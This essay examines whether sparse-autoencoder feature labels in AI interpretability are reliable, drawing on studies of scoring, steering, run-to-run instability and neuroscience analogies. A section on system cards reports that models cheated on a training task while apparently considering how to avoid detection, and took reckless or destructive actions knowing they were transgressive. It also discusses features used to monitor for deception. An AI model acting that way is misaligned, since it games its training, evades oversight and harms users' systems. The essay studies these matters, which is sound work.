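Some public labels don't fit even the texts that activate a feature most strongly. *Follow the Features* (2026) took the four features that its method ranked as most important and looked them up on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels. Only one had both a label and examples. Its label was "numbers after quotes", but in the examples the feature was strongly active at spaces before numbers and at the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's". The mistake may have arisen because an apostrophe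 looks like a quotation mark.

Four features are too few to estimate how common such errors are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran a larger test, using detection to score the labels of autoencoders with about 32,000 features each. Each test used 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. If a typical label wrongly fitted 5% of the texts that did not activate its feature, a score of 0.72 would mean that it fitted only about 49% of the texts that did.

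Mistakes by the judging model also lower these scores. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined cases in which a model trained to describe features had apparently given a wrong answer. Poor labels in the answer key accounted for 43.5% of these cases, and mistakes by the judge for another 11%. Only 27% were straightforward errors by the trained model. These percentages don't measure how many labels are bad overall, because they cover only apparent errors, but they suggest that researchers should be wary of treating automatic labels as the truth.

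*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tells its judging model to be conservative about overly broad labels such as "things" and "important words". It also checks whether the label fits the few words where activity peaks, and does not credit a label that only describes the topic of the whole sentence.

### Good labels from random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether a well-scoring label shows that a model has learned anything. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies could not write a sentence, but in the largest model, the fuzzing scores for their features overlapped with those for the trained version's features. The scores differed more in small models. When the researchers gave each token fresh random numbers every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

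That control suggests that an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to "whale" even in a random network, because the network usually gives the same word the same starting numbers. The label "whale" is then accurate, but it describes a regularity in the text rather than something the network learned. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, whereas features from the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range. A label such as "polite refusals", which covers many different wordings, is therefore better evidence of learning than a label for a single word.

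Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model, holding either its directions or its patterns of activity at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Scores were also close in tests of finding known concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

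The labels in these experiments may still correctly describe what activates each feature. The researchers object to the further claim that the autoencoder has found the features the model itself uses. A readable pattern is weak evidence for that claim, as with the random mixtures of BERT's units.

### Does the feature respond whenever it should?

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose existing label, "third-person singular verbs", was too broad. Sentences written to fit the label failed to activate the feature, which turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. Checking the label against the texts that most strongly activate the feature would not have revealed the error, because "hates" is a third-person singular verb.

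Tian and colleagues measured hit rates without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and had a language model write ten new ones of the same kind. For a feature active on passages about watermelons, the model might write about a watermelon-eating contest. A feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. This method distinguishes features that miss cases from features with bad labels.

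The researchers began with 10,000 features from an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model. They dropped rare features and those that stopped responding when the passages were shortened, which left 2,061. Most did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 in a standard test, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth.

Human annotators compared passages that had failed to activate a feature with real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages and 83% of the real ones as indistinguishable from the feature's other examples, so poor imitation does not explain these misses.

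Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Absorption may be part of the reason, since a larger autoencoder has more room for specialized features that keep a general feature from activating. Its labels can therefore look more exact while its features miss more of what they seem to represent.

These figures may overestimate a label's hit rate. The new passages imitated mostly strong examples, and the filters removed 79% of the sampled features. In an early trial, adding automatic descriptions to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. The researchers thought the descriptions were sometimes too general.

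In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested feature labels by having a language model read each one and write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A label passed if the first five produced more activity on average than the other five. This test is lenient, because a label could pass even if only one of the first five sentences activated the feature. Yet only about 57% of the standard labels passed for one large group of features in Gemma 2.

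The two studies used different autoencoders and selected features differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Together they suggest that many features respond fairly reliably to some kind of input, but that the features' names often describe that input incorrectly.

### Does changing the feature do what the name implies?

Researchers can fix a feature's activity at a chosen level while the model writes, a technique called steering. In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Anthropic used a feature in its Claude 3 Sonnet model that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began claiming to be the bridge.

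This showed that the feature could affect the output in a way that matched its name, but researchers had chosen a striking example and pushed the feature well beyond its normal range. In a later study, Anthropic varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and found that the model's abilities deteriorated significantly outside −5 to 5. A large effect at an extreme setting is therefore weak evidence about what a feature does in ordinary use.

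Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested thousands of less selectively chosen features. They amplified a feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same for two other features chosen at random. A judging model read the first feature's label and tried to pick the matching set of texts. For the group of Gemma 2 features on which 57% of standard labels passed the earlier test, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. If the judge recognised some sets and guessed the others, it recognised only about 24%.

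The group also wrote labels from the words that a feature makes more likely, which they calculated from its direction and the model's output weights. With these labels, the judge chose correctly 56.5% of the time. Labels based on both the texts that activate a feature and its effects did better still.

In one example, a feature was active mainly in passages about business and competition, and turning it up made the model produce words about war. A label based on only one of these observations would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The group compared the two kinds of label for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. One label extended or generalised the other for the remaining 46.

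*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that language models described a feature as a topic when they read the texts that activated it most strongly, but as a way of structuring an answer when they read text generated with the feature turned up. The model containing the feature applied this structure to other topics too. The result covers only one feature, but it shows how a label can describe the texts in which a feature is usually active and miss what the feature does there. Physiologists had the same difficulty when they inferred a cell's function from its preferred stimulus.

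### Features that differ between training runs

Unlike a nerve cell, which exists before anyone records from it, a feature is partly a product of the autoencoder's training, which starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only those starting weights. When two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each were trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one had a close match in the other. For a smaller model, the figure was 42%. Even across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

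Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature's nearest counterpart in another run responded to something quite different. A researcher who saw only that other run might conclude that the model had no feature for those citations.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found more agreement, perhaps because theirs were smaller. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features turned up in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often, and removing them changed the model's predictions much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate.

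Labels help predict which features will reappear. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features but only 11.3% of those for stable ones, whereas "phrase" occurred in 4.1% of the labels for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the label alone.

As a group, unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run, so they are not just noise. But each run divided that region differently, so the individual features depend on the run.

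Picking an autoencoder because it performs well does not help either, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders can behave similarly without learning the same features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a list of features as a useful way to divide up a model's activity, without assuming that the list is complete or unique. If a safety claim depends on one named feature, a sensible minimum would be to check that the feature reappears.

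### Named features in system cards

AI companies publish system cards describing the abilities and risks of new models, and some cards now use named features. In February 2026, Anthropic included autoencoder features among several "practical tools" it tried while assessing Claude Opus 4.6. In April, the company used them more extensively for Claude Mythos Preview, including features for transgressive actions.

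*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the April card, lists feature names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, another summary of the card, reports that an automated system sampled transcripts from the model's training and monitored them using features for deception, distress and other concepts.

Anthropic used gradient attribution to find which features had a causal effect. This method multiplies a feature's activity by the rate at which the output would change if that activity increased slightly. If the activity is 5 and the rate is 0.2, the feature's estimated contribution is 1. The estimate helps to show that a feature matters to what the model does next, but it would be the same whatever the feature was called, so it cannot show that "avoiding suspicion" is the right name.

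The card also used directions associated with emotions and a method that turns internal activity into words. Agreement between methods is useful evidence, especially on cases that nobody used to choose the names, but it is less useful if every method depends on language models that interpret similar texts in similar ways.

By June, the conclusions had become more ambitious. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. If the evidence were a feature labelled "transgressive action" that became active as the model deleted a file, the feature might represent the model's lack of permission, or it might respond to any deletion, or to words like "override".

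Researchers could separate these possibilities with matched pairs of transcripts, in which the model runs the same commands with and without permission. The permitted deletion would serve the same purpose as the antiworm in the toad experiments. If the feature did not activate on it, the name would be much more convincing. Researchers could then turn the feature up or down to test whether the information it carries affects what the model does.

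Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts its analysis of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. This is a reasonable use for imperfect labels, because a suspicious feature can prompt someone to read a transcript more closely, even if it doesn't establish what the transcript means. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also treats its labels cautiously, as brief anchors for the reader instead of definitive names.

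Anthropic has also developed *natural language autoencoders*, which don't need a fixed list of names. With this method, the model learns to explain its own activity in words. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations suggested that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible. The second case is the better test of the method, since researchers could inspect the training data themselves.

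Autoencoders have had mixed results in practice. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an overview from September 2026, concludes that they generally failed to beat simpler methods at useful tasks such as detecting lies. A method can still be good for suggesting what to look for, even if it is poor at detecting things people already know to look for.

### The argument from neuroscience

The history of naming nerve cells suggests a general argument for doubting these labels:

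1. Researchers named brain cells after testing narrow sets of stimuli.
2. Many of the names failed, or had to become more limited, when researchers tried wider input.
3. Names for AI features also come from narrow samples.
4. So many of these names should fail or become more limited too.

The first premise is largely true, though the stimulus sets were narrow in different ways. Hubel and Wiesel used simple shapes that a cat rarely sees alone, while the patients with "Jennifer Aniston" cells saw realistic photographs of very few people. The examples used to label sparse autoencoder features are more like the photographs, because they are natural but each label is based on only a few.

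The second premise is harder to judge because nobody has drawn a random sample of cell names and counted how many held up. Disputed names such as "bug detector" attract more attention than dull ones such as "orientation selective", which held up well on natural images. Some of the failed names misidentified what excited the cell, while others identified it correctly but wrongly described the cell as a detector. Anyone making a forecast about AI labels should specify which kind of failure they predict.

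Automatically generated feature labels should be less reliable on average than published cell names, even if the best labels are just as good. Physiologists usually named cells that seemed remarkable, after hours of work on each, whereas an automatic system labels every feature it can, including weak and muddled ones, based on a few passages.

AI researchers have a good reply to the third premise. Physiologists often could not avoid a narrow sample, but for AI researchers it is mostly a choice, because they have far more data than the labels use. Tian and colleagues searched two million tokens for examples. The sample becomes narrow only when someone gives the describing model a handful of the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and adding weaker ones or testing the label on thousands more takes little work.

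The reply is weaker for rare features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, some features were active on fewer than one token in 100,000, which would give fewer than 20 examples in two million tokens. Features for rare but dangerous behaviour could easily be this rare. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need a reason to think that the same thing goes wrong in both fields. The reason is that researchers in both look for whatever produces the strongest response, name the neuron or feature after it, and then apply that name to weaker responses too. The imaginary "lying" feature shows, without any appeal to the brain, why this can fail. Experiments on features are also better evidence than the analogy, and they support a more specific prediction. Most of the common features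 that Tian and colleagues tested responded to close imitations of their strongest examples, but many automatic labels failed when Gur-Arieh's group tested them on new sentences or on the model's output.

AI researchers can also intervene more easily than neuroscientists. Newsome's group had to train monkeys and stimulate clusters of cells, whereas anyone with access to a model can change one feature at a time. A label that passes tests of precision, hit rate and effect would have better support than almost any name in neuroscience. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that existing naming systems had focused on what activates a feature and ignored its effect on the output.

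The most serious remaining problem is that a model in use may be given text unlike the text used to label its features. Tian and colleagues drew their examples from web pages and other public collections, cut into pieces of 128 tokens. A model working as an agent may process thousands of lines of code, error messages and its own earlier reasoning. Some people will also write unusual text to get past its safeguards.

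Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that a large collection of text can miss what a feature responds to. They studied 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as "dead" because no text in its data had activated them. They wrote inputs based on the words each feature promotes, and these activated 62% of the features in one part of the model and 9% in another. Many of the successful inputs were just a start marker and a single token, which is unlike natural text. Still, the label "dead" had depended on the collection as much as on the feature. Similarly, one of Hubel and Wiesel's cells seemed almost unresponsive until they held up a piece of black tape.

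As with the imaginary bug cell, a feature's precision falls when the thing it is named for becomes rarer. Suppose a "deception" feature is active in 90% of texts that involve deception and 0.5% of the rest. Its precision is about 65% on web pages if one in 100 involves deception, but below 2% on an agent's work sessions if only one in 10,000 does. The false-alarm rate might also change, since software logs are full of words like "hidden", "masked" and "spoof". Researchers would have to measure that rate on a random sample of real sessions, including those in which the feature was only weakly active.
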